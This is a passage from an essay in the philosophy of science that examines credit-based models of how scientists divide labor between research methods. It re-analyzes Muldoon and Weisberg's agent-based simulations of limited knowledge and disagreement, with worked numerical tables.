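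Kitcher's evidence-relative chances have the same difficulty. A record of 3 successes in 20 doesn't determine a single probability, so two careful chemists could estimate different chances from it without either making a mistake.

The subjective reading also changes the meaning of the assumption. If a success function is only what scientists believe, there is no true function for them to know, and they can only agree or disagree with one another. It also becomes unclear whose beliefs define the community optimum. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations give each scientist a personal estimate of how easy a project is and compare the outcome with the one that "true" values would produce. This comparison requires a fact that the scientists can be wrong about. The evidence-relative reading could supply one, as could luck in the search.

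Disagreement can help the community, as Kitcher's phlogiston fable showed. Suppose that 30 of the 100 high-minded chemists think method II is better. They will work on it without a prize, and the community will succeed 81% of the time, about as often as the prize-seekers do. Credit matters most when everyone agrees, so dropping the assumption that they do weakens the case that science needs credit to divide its labor. But disagreement doesn't tend to produce the right number of dissenters. If only three chemists preferred method II, for example, the community would gain little.

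Kitcher's general formulation lets scientists differ both in their goals and in how they rate the options. He then knowingly assumes agreement, giving them all the same goals and a single "objective" rating, because the problem "only becomes more complicated" otherwise.

### Kitcher's reply

Kitcher answered the objection that his chemists know too much by saying that he only puts numbers on rough judgments, such as that a method is overcrowded or needs a critical mass. He follows the example of confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies how evidence supports theories.

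This is a good answer to anyone who objects to numbers as such. It also shows that scientists have opinions about the relevant subject, which is how a project's chance of success changes as more people join it. Scientists who call a project "overcrowded" are judging what one more person would add, and those who say it needs a "critical mass" are judging the shape of the curve. Someone with views only about which method was best would not use either term.

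Rough judgments may also be enough to support Kitcher's modest claim for the prize-seekers. In the example with diminishing returns, the first chemist to switch expects 1.5% of the prize instead of 0.6%, so she would switch even if she thought method II half as promising as it is. The community also does not need to reach the exact optimum. Any division with between 28 and 60 chemists on method II has at least an 80% chance of success, compared with 83% for the best division. Even if only ten chemists leave method I, the chance rises from 60% to 71%.

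Under the success function assumption, everyone has the same function, and it is the true one. The comparison with confirmation theory gives less support to these parts of the assumption than to its precision. Giving a scientist exact degrees of belief represents her as more precise than she is, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate or the same as other scientists'. Many confirmation theorists allow two reasonable people to start from different probabilities. The assumption therefore needs a defense of accuracy and agreement as well as precision.

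Shared errors are the most damaging because they don't cancel out. If all the chemists believe that method II needs a critical mass when one person could make progress on it, nobody will be the first to try it. The community's chance of success then stays at 60%, even though the chemists' judgments are as definite as Kitcher requires. Such errors matter most for Strevens's explanation of the priority rule, which works only if real scientists' rough judgments are good enough to bring them near the optimum.

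### Predicting what research will find

The philosopher Jamie Shaw argues in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018) that these models all depend on a "projection postulate", the claim that we can predict the content of future research with reasonable accuracy. Kitcher doesn't say how fallible people could learn the probabilities, and his model cannot recommend any distribution of resources without them. Strevens assumes a central planner who always knows the true success functions, but doesn't explain how anyone could determine a program's intrinsic potential. Shaw notes Strevens's admission that "optimality may be out of reach" without this knowledge, and calls this a universal obstacle. Weisberg and Muldoon later built a model in which scientists explore unknown territory instead of consulting success functions. Shaw thinks that even this model makes a weaker assumption of the same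 kind, that the framework the scientists share will hold up.

Shaw takes two arguments against the postulate from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher best known for denying that science has a fixed method. The first starts from ideas that came back after scientists had abandoned them, such as the motion of the earth, which Ptolemy called "entirely ridiculous". Nobody explores an idea completely, so we can only forecast what it will yield by a given date, and an idea that looks worse over the next ten years may yield more over a hundred. If the later date is too distant for us to assign any probability, we cannot say which idea is better to pursue. Shaw concludes that only urgency can justify choosing by the earlier date.

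The second argument is that attempts to justify such forecasts are circular, whether they appeal to scientific method, expert judgment or background knowledge. Scientists discover the limits of a method or a body of knowledge by developing rivals to it, but funders who followed a forecast based on the established view would neglect those rivals. As for expert judgment, Shaw cites studies in which grant reviewers favored established approaches and often disagreed with one another.

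In Kitcher's example of the very important molecule, chemists have to judge how likely they are to find the structure, not predict what it is, and Kitcher stipulates that they will recognize a correct answer when they see one. Shaw describes p(n) as the probability that a theory will turn out to be true, whereas Kitcher introduces it for methods and, when discussing theories, treats their truth separately from how they respond to effort. The first argument is strongest when projects have different goals whose value may change. Shaw's example is work on the radiation of heated bodies, which in 1910 counted as research on quantum mechanics and only later turned out to be research on the greenhouse effect as well. Kitcher's two methods, by contrast, aim at the same structure, which has the same value whichever method finds it.

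The best division still depends on how long the community has, so the chemists need to agree on a deadline as well as on the probabilities. The second argument applies fully to an untried method, which has no record of similar cases and which experts may dislike because it is unfamiliar. Muldoon and Weisberg make much the same point about revolutionary science.

Shaw does allow for prediction within what Kuhn called normal science, where researchers take a shared framework for granted and work out its details. Shaw draws on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote about the economics of research in the 1870s. Peirce observed that when chemistry was young, Dr. Wollaston could make great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, but that by Peirce's own time a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. Each addition to knowledge costs more than the last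 and is worth less. Shaw thinks one could construct curves showing these diminishing returns before a program begins, though the evidence for them is too messy to base policy on. This is a large concession, because it means people could know something about how returns change with effort without knowing what the research will find.

For new ideas, Shaw favors a lottery in which reviewers reject crank proposals and give every other proposal an equal chance, on the view that all conjectures start out equally risky. But knowing that projects have equal prospects isn't enough to decide how widely to spread scientists among them. Suppose there are 100 scientists and two projects, each with a ceiling of 40% on its chance of success. If returns diminish in the same way for both, an even split is best. If both success curves are S-shaped and each project needs 150 people to reach its ceiling, the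 community succeeds 30% of the time with everyone on one project and 21% of the time with an even split. A lottery can decide which project goes first, but the right size for the grants still depends on the shape of the curves.

### Judging an idea's promise

Duerr and Fischer are more optimistic about choosing between ideas. They also start from Peirce, and they separate accepting an idea from pursuing it. Scientists need evidence that a theory is true or at least adequate to accept it, but to pursue it they need reason to think that the likely gain in knowledge justifies the effort. If two projects differ only in expected gain or only in effort, the one with more gain or less effort is better. Usually they differ in both, and someone has to weigh the gain against the effort.

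Some of these judgments don't require a forecast of the result. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists could argue that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider would be informative whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. They could see that the search was worthwhile without knowing how it would end, which seems inconsistent with a strict reading of Shaw's postulate.

For most ideas there is no such guarantee, and Duerr and Fischer look for signs of promise instead. An idea is promising if it may explain a lot, connect facts that seemed unrelated, or suggest what to do next. It takes little effort to pursue if it is simple, or if researchers can borrow tools from fields they already understand. Scientists will give these qualities different weights, so Duerr and Fischer ask them to compare their weights with theories they admire and with their general views about science, and to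 adjust all three until they fit together. Scientists reach a considered judgment this way without a formula. They mostly treat likelihoods qualitatively, and two rational people may still disagree. Duerr and Fischer say that whether a project was well chosen is a separate question from whether it ends in progress or a dead end.

Shaw could object that this brings back the bias Feyerabend complained about. Duerr and Fischer count familiarity and a good fit with established science in an idea's favor, because both make it easier to work on, and a truly new idea often has neither. They partly answer this objection by pointing to cases where their standards would favor outsiders, including alternatives to standard quantum mechanics. Still, they show only that one can give reasons for preferring an idea. They don't show that the preferred ideas succeed more often, which would require a record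 of such judgments and their outcomes.

Their account also has no variable for the number of people working on an idea. When they discuss pluralism, the view that science should pursue several approaches at once, they say that their method could select the approaches, either by setting a minimum standard or by ranking the candidates. Kitcher's community already has two approaches and needs to know how many chemists should work on each.

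### From a ranking to a curve

"Knowing the chances" can therefore mean knowing which project is better, how much better it is, or how each project's chance changes with effort. Past cases and signs of promise can often support a ranking, but the same ranking can fit very different divisions of labor. For example, Method I is better whether the ceilings are 50% and 49% or 50% and 1%, but with 100 chemists and k = 0.05, the best division is an even split in the first case and 89 to 11 in the second.

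Knowing how much better one method is helps a chemist more than knowing only which is better. If both methods' chances of success rise quickly enough with added workers to be near their ceilings, Kitcher's prize-seekers divide in proportion to those ceilings. A chemist who knows that one ceiling is twice the other can then predict a split of roughly two to one. But she also has to know that the methods are near their ceilings, which depends on the curve relating each method's chance of success to its number of workers.

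Suppose everyone agrees that method II would have a 30% chance of success with 40 chemists working on it. Both of these curves fit that estimate.

| Chemists on method II | Chance of success if returns diminish | Chance of success if the function is S-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 22% | 15% |
| 40 | 30% | 30% |

If all 100 chemists are on method I with a 60% chance of success, each expects 0.6% of the prize. Under the first curve, the next chemist gains by switching, others follow, and the community settles at 68 and 32 with an 86% chance of success. Under the second curve, nobody switches and the chance stays at 60%. The chemists can agree on which method is better, and on its chance with 40 people, without knowing whether one of them should be the first to switch.

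How much of the curve chemists need to know depends on the reward and on where people already are. When chemists share the prize equally and both methods have plenty of people, one more person barely changes either method's chance of success, so the present chances are nearly enough. Under Marge, a chemist's reward is the slope of the curve, and anyone looking for the community optimum needs the slopes too. If nobody is working on a method, even an egoist competing for the prize needs its curve, because its present chance of success is zero and she has to guess what one person could do. The method's past record may not help her if it comes from a time when many people were working on it.

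## Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations

Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much the results depend on the two knowledge assumptions by simulating scientists who know less about the projects and about one another. Usually, too many of these scientists chose the easier project, and Muldoon and Weisberg concluded that the credit models are not robust. But they reported only how many scientists were on the wrong project, not how far the community's chance of success fell. In most of their runs, that chance would hardly have fallen.

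### How the simulation works

A calculation for one representative scientist cannot show what happens when scientists know different things. Muldoon and Weisberg therefore wrote an agent-based model, a computer simulation that tracks each individual, or "agent", separately. All of their runs have two projects, and most have 500 agents.

The agents have random positions on a 35 by 35 grid whose opposite edges are joined, forming a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Distance represents how readily two scientists communicate, not how far apart they work. Each agent can see only what others within a certain radius are working on. No two cells are more than √578 (about 24) units apart, so an agent with that radius sees the whole community.

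Each agent starts on a random project, and the agents then take turns in random order. On her turn, an agent counts the people she can see on each project, works out how much she would add to each project's chance of success, and picks the project with the larger expected reward. In the reported runs, the reward follows Strevens's Marge rule. Each agent takes ten turns, because her best choice may change after others have moved.

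The success function is

p(N) = K / (1 + e^(−rN))

where N is the number of people on the project, K is the ceiling and r is the responsiveness, which Muldoon and Weisberg call "easiness".

They call this the logistic growth equation and say they are following Kitcher. But Kitcher's S-shaped function starts at zero and rises slowly until a method has a critical mass of people. The function Muldoon and Weisberg print is only the upper half of an S. It is steepest at N = 0, and for every positive N each additional worker adds less than the one before. In a footnote, they say that their function departs slightly from Strevens's requirement of diminishing returns and that their conclusions also hold for the part of the curve where returns diminish, but for the printed function that part is the whole curve.

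The simulations relax the distribution and success function assumptions but keep diminishing returns. So they don't show how ignorance affects a community whose projects need a critical mass of scientists, where people can get stuck on one project even with full information.

The printed function also gives a project with no workers a K/2 chance of success, because e⁰ = 1. This does not affect what agents choose under Marge, since their rewards depend only on how much the chance rises. It would make a large difference under Kitcher's rule of equal shares, where a lone scientist on a project would expect slightly more than K/2, while each of 499 scientists on a project would expect about K/499. The function also understates the loss from abandoning a project.

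### The division with full knowledge

When every agent can see all the others and knows the true success functions, the simulation behaves like Strevens's model. In a small community, everyone works on the easier project. In a larger one, a minority works on the harder project, and in a still larger one, a majority does. Strevens gives no numbers to compare with, so Muldoon and Weisberg could only check that the pattern was the same.

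The printed function shows where these changes happen. The calculations in the rest of this discussion use that function but are not Muldoon and Weisberg's. Unless other values are given, they use the values from Muldoon and Weisberg's later runs, where r is 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one, and the ceilings are equal.

The first person on a project adds about rK/4 to its chance of success, which is 0.75% of the ceiling on the easier project and 0.5% on the harder one. In a community of up to about 44 people, even the last person to join the easier project adds more than the first person on the harder project would, so nobody should work on the harder one. Above 44, some people should, and above about 125, most should. By then the easier project's chance of success has risen much of the way to its ceiling, and more people would still help the harder project.

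For 500 agents, both projects are near their ceilings at the best division, and the slopes of their success functions are equal approximately where

0.02 × e^(−0.02n) = 0.03 × e^(−0.03(500 − n))

Solving for n gives 292 agents on the harder project and 208 on the easier one. Credit-seeking agents reach the same division under Marge when they know everything.

Muldoon and Weisberg don't print this division, but it is consistent with one of their remarks. In some runs they raise the easier project's r from 0.03 to 0.06, and they say it then needs "almost 14% fewer agents". With r = 0.06 the best division is 361 and 139, so the easier project needs 69 fewer people, which is 13.8% of the 500.

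### Scientists who see only their neighbors

Muldoon and Weisberg think that scientists seldom know what everyone in their field is doing. There are too many scientists and research programs, and scientists mostly hear about the work of people in their own laboratory, people nearby and people they already know. The distribution assumption may hold in small fields, and Muldoon and Weisberg agree with Kitcher that the search for the structure of DNA took place in one. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) also describes races of that kind, toward a single definite answer, as especially suited to credit models.

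To test the assumption, they kept the 500 agents and the equal ceilings and reduced the radius of vision from 24 units to 1. With full vision, most agents worked on the harder project. As the radius shrank, more of them chose the easier one. At 12 units or less, most did, and below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. This reversal seems to be what they mean in their abstract by outcomes "qualitatively opposite" to those of the original models.

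This happens because agents treat the people they can see as the whole community. With 500 agents on 1,225 square units, an agent with a radius of 12 sees about 185 people on average, and an agent with a radius of 7 sees about 63. She then chooses as she would in a community of that size. Since small communities should concentrate on the easier project, these agents concentrate on it.

With r at 0.02 and 0.03, the majority should move from one project to the other when agents see about 125 people, at a radius of about 10. No one should work on the harder project when agents see fewer than about 44 people, at a radius of about 6. Muldoon and Weisberg found these changes at radii of 12 and 7. They don't give the values of r for these runs, but values about a third lower would put both changes close to those radii.

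The agents' mistake can be enormous. Suppose that all 500 are on the easier project and one of them sees only 40 people. She thinks that one more person there adds about 0.5% of the ceiling. In fact the 500th person adds about a hundred-millionth of it, and she could add half a million times as much by starting on the harder project. She is nearly right about how much one person could add to the harder project, but she greatly overestimates how much she adds to the easier one.

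This also explains why, when Muldoon and Weisberg packed the agents more densely, the radius had to be much smaller before the division changed. The agents count their neighbors, and in a denser population the same radius takes in more of them. With four times as many agents on the torus, an agent needs only half the radius to see the same number. Muldoon and Weisberg say instead that a small sample is more representative of the population when people are closer together, but these agents don't use their neighbors as a sample.

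### Could scientists extrapolate?

An obvious improvement would be to have agents treat the people they see as a sample. An agent who sees 60 people on one project and 40 on the other could infer that the whole community is divided in the same proportion. Muldoon and Weisberg agree that this is probably how real scientists judge their field, but they don't think it would fix the models, for two reasons.

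One reason is that the samples would be biased. Members of a laboratory tend to work on similar problems, and scientists talk about research mostly with people who share their interests. The other reason, which Muldoon and Weisberg consider more serious, is that Marge requires actual numbers, not proportions. A scientist would have to scale up her sample, and she has no good way to find out how many people work in her field. Membership of professional societies and attendance at conferences are poor guides.

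The second problem matters less than Muldoon and Weisberg suggest, at least with their function. Suppose every agent sees the correct proportions but thinks the community has 250 members instead of 500. The agents will then divide in the proportions that are best for 250 people, which puts 282 of the real 500 on the harder project instead of 292. If they think there are only 125 members, they will split evenly. They would abandon the harder project only if they thought the community had fewer than about 44 members, less than a tenth of its true size. Scientists surely misjudge the size of their field, but most could probably estimate it more accurately than that.

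The bias is harder to dismiss. The simulations do not include it, since Muldoon and Weisberg scatter the two projects' initial workers at random over the torus. They say that clustering would make matters worse, but it isn't clear that it would do so in the same direction. A scientist whose contacts all work on her own project will overestimate how crowded it is. Under Marge this gives her a reason to leave, whether her project is the easier or the harder one. Such a community might suffer from too much switching rather than from everyone crowding onto the easier project.

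So the radius runs show that credit can fail badly when scientists don't realize how large their field is. Credit might still work if scientists who see only part of their field tried to allow for the rest, which the agents in these runs never do.

### Scientists who disagree about difficulty

To test the success function assumption, Muldoon and Weisberg restored full vision and gave each agent its own estimate of r. All the agents know that the function is logistic and know the true ceilings. Their estimates of r come from a normal distribution centered on the true value, so the agents are right on average, and a larger variance means they disagree more.

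When the variance is zero, the agents divide correctly. As the variance increases, too many work on the easier project. The table compares the reported share of misplaced agents with the share calculated from the printed function. The calculation finds the division at which the proportion of agents who prefer the harder project equals the proportion working on it, assuming that each agent's estimates for the two projects are independent. The calculated shares are rounded to the nearest half a percentage point.

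| Variance of estimates | Standard deviation | Easier project r = 0.03: reported | Calculated | Easier project r = 0.06: reported | Calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000025 | 0.005 | 1% | 1% | over 2% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 2.5% | over 4% | 4.5% |
| 0.0004 | 0.02 | 7% | 7% | nearly 12% | 11.5% |

The close match suggests that the calculation captures what happens in the simulation. At the best division, an agent with correct beliefs would add the same amount to either project. When agents' beliefs are scattered, roughly half think they would add more to the harder project and half to the easier one. The best division puts 292 agents on the harder project, but only about 250 want to be there, so some leave.

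The community settles somewhere between the best division and an even one. It stops short of an even split because, as people leave the harder project, an additional person there becomes more valuable, so agents whose estimates are not too far off stay or come back. The more the agents disagree, the closer the division gets to even.

This also explains why the error is larger when the easier project has r = 0.06. The harder project then needs 361 people, so the best division is further from an even split and scattered beliefs can do more harm. Muldoon and Weisberg correctly attribute the larger error to the greater difference in difficulty between the projects, but that difference matters because it moves the best division away from an even split.

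An agent who overestimates a project's r can be less eager to join it. With 292 people on the harder project, someone who thinks its r is 0.03 believes that it has almost reached its ceiling, so she underestimates what she would add by a factor of about 12. Someone who thinks r is 0.01 believes that the project is still far from its ceiling, and overestimates what she would add by a factor of about 8. In a large community, the agents who choose the harder project therefore tend to be those who overestimate its difficulty.

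### Why the error reverses in a small community

Muldoon and Weisberg also simulated a community of only 50 agents and found the opposite error. Even at the smallest variance, about 17% of the agents were on the harder project when they should have been on the easier one. Muldoon and Weisberg report this reversal but don't explain it.

The pull toward an even split accounts for it. With 50 agents and r at 0.02 and 0.03, the best division puts 44 on the easier project and only 6 on the harder one. A pull toward the middle now takes people away from the easier project. The calculation puts about 14 agents on the harder project instead of 6, so 16% of the community is misplaced, which is close to the reported figure. (The article doesn't make clear whether the easier project's r was 0.03 or 0.06 in this run. With 0.06 the calculation gives about 5%, so it was probably 0.03.)

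Disagreement therefore makes scientists divide more evenly than they should, but it does not make them prefer easy projects. The easier project gets too many scientists if its best share is below half and too few if it is above half, and that best share depends on the size of the community.

### Agents who think that help does harm

The largest variance is a problem because it makes some estimates of r negative, and an agent with a negative estimate believes that every additional worker makes the project less likely to succeed. The article doesn't mention this. The standard deviation is 0.02, which equals the true value of r for the harder project, so about 16% of the estimates for that project will be negative. For the easier project, about 7% are negative when r is 0.03, and almost none when it is 0.06.

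Muldoon and Weisberg don't say what they did with these draws. The calculated figures in the table include them, so an agent with a negative estimate for the harder project almost always avoids it. Replacing the negative draws with new ones would give about 5% misplaced instead of 7%, and 8% or 9% instead of nearly 12%. The reported figures fit much better if Muldoon and Weisberg kept the negative values or counted them as zero.

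If so, between a quarter and a third of the misplacement in these two runs comes from agents who believe that their help can only harm a project or make no difference. Crowding does harm some real projects, but the simulation isn't meant to represent them. A distribution with only positive values, such as the lognormal, would have avoided the problem. The runs with smaller variances are more informative because at most about 2% of their estimates are negative.

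### Both kinds of ignorance together

In their last set of runs, Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two kinds of ignorance, using 500 agents, r at 0.02 and 0.03, a variance of 0.0001 and a shrinking radius. At radii between 24 and 9 units, too many agents chose the easier project, and the error was worse than with either kind of ignorance alone. They report that between 9 and 5 units the agents "actually improved their allocation" and came closer to the division that full knowledge would produce.

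They explain this as two errors canceling out. Agents with a small radius overestimate how much the easier project needs them. But when estimates of r vary, some of these agents think the harder project is easier than it is and choose it. Muldoon and Weisberg add that this happens "not for an epistemically interesting reason", meaning that the agents do better by luck and not because they know more.

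The errors should start to cancel when agents see fewer than about 125 people. Agents who see more than that act like a community in which most should be on the harder project, so scattered beliefs move some of them to the easier one and add to the effect of the small radius. Agents who see fewer act like a community in which most should be on the easier project, and scattered beliefs move some of them back to the harder one. With 500 agents on the torus, an agent sees 125 people at a radius of about 10, close to the radius of 9 that Muldoon and Weisberg found.

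However, it is unclear from the article whether the division was better at a radius of 5 than at 9, or only better than it would have been with a small radius and accurate beliefs. The calculation supports only the second, weaker claim. At a radius of 5, nearly 30% of agents would be on the harder project, compared with none if their beliefs were accurate. But at a radius of 9, almost half would be on it, which is closer to the best division of 58%.

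### Misplaced people and lost success

Muldoon and Weisberg judge each outcome by the number of agents on the wrong project. They call the majority's move to the easier project "a severe misallocation" and even the smaller errors in the belief runs "considerable". But the community divides its labor in order to succeed, and it can have many agents on the wrong project and still succeed almost as often as it would under the best division.

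In the table, both projects have the same ceiling, and the community's payoff is the sum of their chances of success, because Muldoon and Weisberg say they add payoffs. Adding them suits two projects with separate discoveries, or Kitcher's simplified case in which only one method can work. The last column rescales the printed function so that a project with no workers has no chance of success. This doesn't change the best division or anyone's choice under Marge.

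| Agents on the harder project, of 500 | Share of agents misplaced | Success lost, printed function | Success lost, if an empty project cannot succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 292 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 257 | 7% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 38% | 6% | 11% |
| 50 | 48% | 13% | 27% |
| 0 | 58% | 25% | 50% |

In the worst belief run with these values of r, 7% of the agents are misplaced and the community loses less than 0.1% of its expected success. With r = 0.06 for the easier project, nearly 12% are misplaced, but the loss is still below 0.1%. The run with 50 agents has the highest share of misplaced agents of any belief run, about 17%, and the loss there is about 0.25%, or about 1% if a project with no agents can't succeed.

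These losses are so small for two reasons. First, at the best division, moving one person takes almost exactly as much from one project as it adds to the other, so small errors in the division make little difference. This would be true of any smooth success function with an optimum in the middle. Second, 500 people are more than enough for these two projects. At the best division, both reach more than 99% of their ceilings, and the harder project would still reach over 98% with 200 people.

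In the radius runs, by contrast, the community loses a quarter of its expected success when the radius is so small that nobody works on the harder project, and half if a project with no one working on it can't succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg emphasize the change at a radius of 12, when most agents move to the easier project, but that change by itself reduces expected success very little. An even split reduces it by only about 0.1% or 0.2%. The serious losses come at smaller radii, when almost nobody works on the harder project.

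Other researchers have measured the damage more directly. Work on credit in algorithmic game theory, such as *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2022), uses the "price of anarchy", which compares the best possible outcome with the worst one that self-interested people can settle on. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest costs nothing. Applied to the simulated outcomes, the same kind of comparison gives 1.0008 for the run with 7% misplaced and 1.33 for the division with nobody on the harder project. (The second number is about 2 if an empty project can't succeed.)

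### What the runs imply for Kitcher and Strevens

The belief runs support the credit models more than Muldoon and Weisberg allow. Agents whose estimates of r are scattered around the truth still come close to the optimum, even when the typical error is a third or half of the true value, so Kitcher's modest claim survives. On this evidence, the model is robust if that means the community succeeds about as often despite these errors, though not if it means that nobody ends up on the wrong project.

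But the belief runs are also an easy test, because the agents know the shape of the function and the ceilings, and their errors in r cancel out on average. Scientists who learned from the same textbooks could all be wrong in the same direction. If all 500 agents believed the harder project's r was 0.01 instead of 0.02, they would put 348 people on it instead of 292. They would lose only about 0.3%, again because there are plenty of people for both projects. In a community of 100, the same mistake would put 23 people on the harder project instead of 45, and the community would lose almost 2%, or 5% if an empty project can't succeed.

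Diminishing returns also limit the damage here, because even agents with poor estimates will usually see some reason to start on an empty project once the other one is crowded. With S-shaped functions, a community that underestimated a neglected project could leave it empty. Muldoon and Weisberg did not test this case, although it is the one in which wrong beliefs could do the most harm.

The radius runs are stronger evidence against the models. They show that credit-seekers need a rough idea of how many people are already working on a project, and that without it they can all choose the same one. Muldoon and Weisberg note that the criticism also applies to a 1999 model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, which has no success functions but still assumes that scientists know how their colleagues are divided.

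Muldoon and Weisberg also reject Kitcher's suggestion that making the model more realistic would mainly complicate the mathematics. They point out that slightly more complex models behave in qualitatively different ways, and they would rather build a new framework in which scientists learn as they go. The radius runs support the first point, because they show that the harder project could end up with no scientists. A model built on a representative scientist who sees everyone would not have revealed this.

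Muldoon and Weisberg mainly target Strevens's claim that the priority rule brings science close to the best division of labor. All the figures they report come from Marge, so they have to argue from those runs to the priority rule. They say that when two projects are equally easy but one has a higher ceiling, relaxing the assumptions sends too many agents to that one. They argue that adding the priority rule would make the crowding much worse, and that perhaps nobody would work on the other project at all.

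Muldoon and Weisberg give no numbers for this case and report no run with the priority rule. The argument is plausible for agents with a small radius, because they act as if they were in a small community, which should concentrate on the project with the higher ceiling. Scattered beliefs about r should have the opposite effect in a large community, pulling agents toward an even split. If the ceilings are 60% and 30% and r is 0.02 for both projects, the best division of 500 agents under Muldoon and Weisberg's additive payoffs puts 268 on the stronger project and 232 on the weaker. An even split would then leave too few agents on the stronger project, and the priority rule's extra incentive to join it could correct part of the error instead of adding to it.

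## Whether the failed test calls for a different kind of model

Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that the credit models are too far from real communities to explain how scientists divide their work, and they call for a new framework. But they agree with Kitcher that communities are often right to pursue more than one approach and that selfish motives can help. They also accept Strevens's argument for any community where the two knowledge assumptions hold.

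### What follows for Kitcher and for Strevens

Kitcher claims only that prize-seekers do better than high-minded scientists under some conditions, so simulations in which those conditions fail cannot refute him. His claim would be uninteresting, though, if the advantage disappeared whenever scientists' knowledge was slightly incomplete. Disagreement about difficulty did the simulated communities almost no harm, so the serious challenge to his claim comes from the runs in which agents saw only their neighbors. Those runs all used Marge, so they don't test Muldoon and Weisberg's claim that the priority rule would make the crowding worse.

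The example of the hundred chemists allows a rough check. As before, returns diminish, the ceilings are 60% and 30%, and k is 0.05. At most one method can work, so the priority rule amounts to Kitcher's shared prize. Suppose each chemist sees a representative fraction of the community and, like the simulated agents, mistakes it for the whole.

| Share of the community each chemist sees | Marge: division (I/II) | Chance of success | Shared prize: division (I/II) | Chance of success |
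| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 57/43 | 83.0% | 72/28 | 81.0% |
| Half | 64/36 | 82.6% | 84/16 | 75.6% |
| A quarter | 76/24 | 79.6% | 100/0 | 59.6% |

In this example, Muldoon and Weisberg are right about the priority rule. If all the colleagues a chemist can see are using method I, she leaves it once she sees 14 of them if she is rewarded under Marge, but only once she sees 33 if she is competing for the prize. As the number of colleagues she can see grows, what she adds to the method shrinks faster than her share of the prize.

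This is a problem for Strevens, who needs the rule to bring the community close to the optimum. When the chemists see half the community, the prize leaves them 7 points short. Kitcher's claim still holds, because they do better than high-minded chemists, who all choose method I and succeed 60% of the time. The advantage disappears only when each chemist sees fewer than about a third of the community. Real scientists would also make some allowance for colleagues they can't see.

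Muldoon and Weisberg suggest that the incentives of science were designed for communities that fitted the knowledge assumptions much better than today's do. They offer no evidence for this history. If it is true, it helps Strevens explain why science has the priority rule, but not why science should keep it. The rule could have taken hold because it worked in small fields whose members all knew one another, and then survived into large fields where it works less well.

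### What a failed robustness test shows

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters when a model's result disappears under changed assumptions. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, argues that it depends on what else is known about the assumption. He builds on the philosopher James Woodward, who points out that Newton's law of gravitation predicts the wrong orbits if one changes the gravitational constant. Nobody counts this against the law, because the constant has a single value and physicists know it. Woodward contrasts this with economic models of how much people care about one another's payoffs, whose success depends on a few parameters. There is no evidence favoring particular values for these parameters, and the values probably vary from person to person. A result that depends on one particular value of such a parameter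 is suspect.

If modelers know that an assumption is false and know what should take its place, they can simply replace it. Fuller calls this de-idealization and distinguishes it from robustness analysis, which compares several assumptions that may all be false.

Muldoon and Weisberg's experiment with the radius of vision is closer to de-idealization. Nobody in a large field sees what everyone else is doing, so a smaller radius is more realistic, although it adds the false assumption that scientists mistake their neighbors for the whole field. If credit stops working with a smaller radius, the fact that it works when everyone sees everything is no defense. Their experiment with beliefs is more like robustness analysis, since nobody knows how much real scientists disagree about a project's responsiveness. The credit models passed this test, judged by the community's chance of success.

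Neither experiment varied the shape of the success function. Modelers choose such shapes to make the mathematics manageable, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, economists and philosophers of science whom Fuller discusses, think that a result is most seriously damaged when it fails to be robust to changes in assumptions of this kind. A result that needs one particular formula may be an artifact of that formula. By this standard, diminishing returns is the weakest point of the credit models, because an S-shaped function can keep all hundred chemists on method I even when they know everything.

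Fuller also replies to this that one formula sometimes fits better than its rivals, even though all of them are strictly false. A biologist might find that the amount of prey each predator catches rises roughly in a straight line as prey become more common. She should then use the straight line, and it no longer matters much that other formulas would give different results. So Strevens could defend diminishing returns by showing that real projects have them.

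Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, see more value in results that are not robust. They treat a model as one premise in a larger argument, so how realistic it has to be depends on the conclusion. A highly idealized model may be enough to show that something is possible. When later modelers change an assumption and lose the result, they learn which conclusions depend on which premises. Comparing models with different results can therefore uncover dependencies that no single model would show. On this view, Muldoon and Weisberg discovered that credit divides labor less well when scientists see less of one another's work, which is a testable hypothesis about real fields.

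But the map doesn't show where real science lies on it. Aydinonat and colleagues cite several critics who make this point. Thicke says that real communities often bear only "a very distant sort of similarity" to formal models of science. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor think it makes sense to take a highly robust effect more seriously as a finding about real communities. Frey and Šešelja used a more complex model to argue that simplicity may have drawbacks. Aydinonat and colleagues themselves consider it premature to base science policy on toy models.

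Pesonen notes in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* that the current models are neither calibrated nor checked against data, but thinks they are still useful for forming concepts and hypotheses. People who work with a model learn to recognize its typical consequences without calculating them. Someone who has worked through the S-shaped case, for instance, will start to notice neglected methods that no one has a reason to try alone. Pesonen also sees a danger that models and theory will keep reinforcing each other with no data to correct them.

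Kitcher needs only to explain how selfish scientists could come to divide their work among different approaches, so a model without data is enough for him. Strevens also needs evidence that real scientists know enough about each approach's chance of success, and that real returns diminish enough, for the priority rule to work as he says.

### Exploring a landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon had already published a new framework when they called for one in their 2011 paper. They represent a research topic, such as how young children engage in pretend play, as a grid of 101 by 101 squares with opposite edges joined. Each square is an approach to the topic, a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height of a square is the importance of what one would learn by taking that approach. Two hills rise from a plain where all the approaches are worthless. Scientists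 start at random places on the plain and learn a square's height by visiting it. Some also look at the neighboring squares and see which ones others have visited.

They move by one of three rules.

- Controls ignore everyone else. They step forward, and keep going if the new square is higher than the last. If it is lower, they step back and turn in a random direction. If it is equally high, they have a 2% chance of setting off in a random direction.
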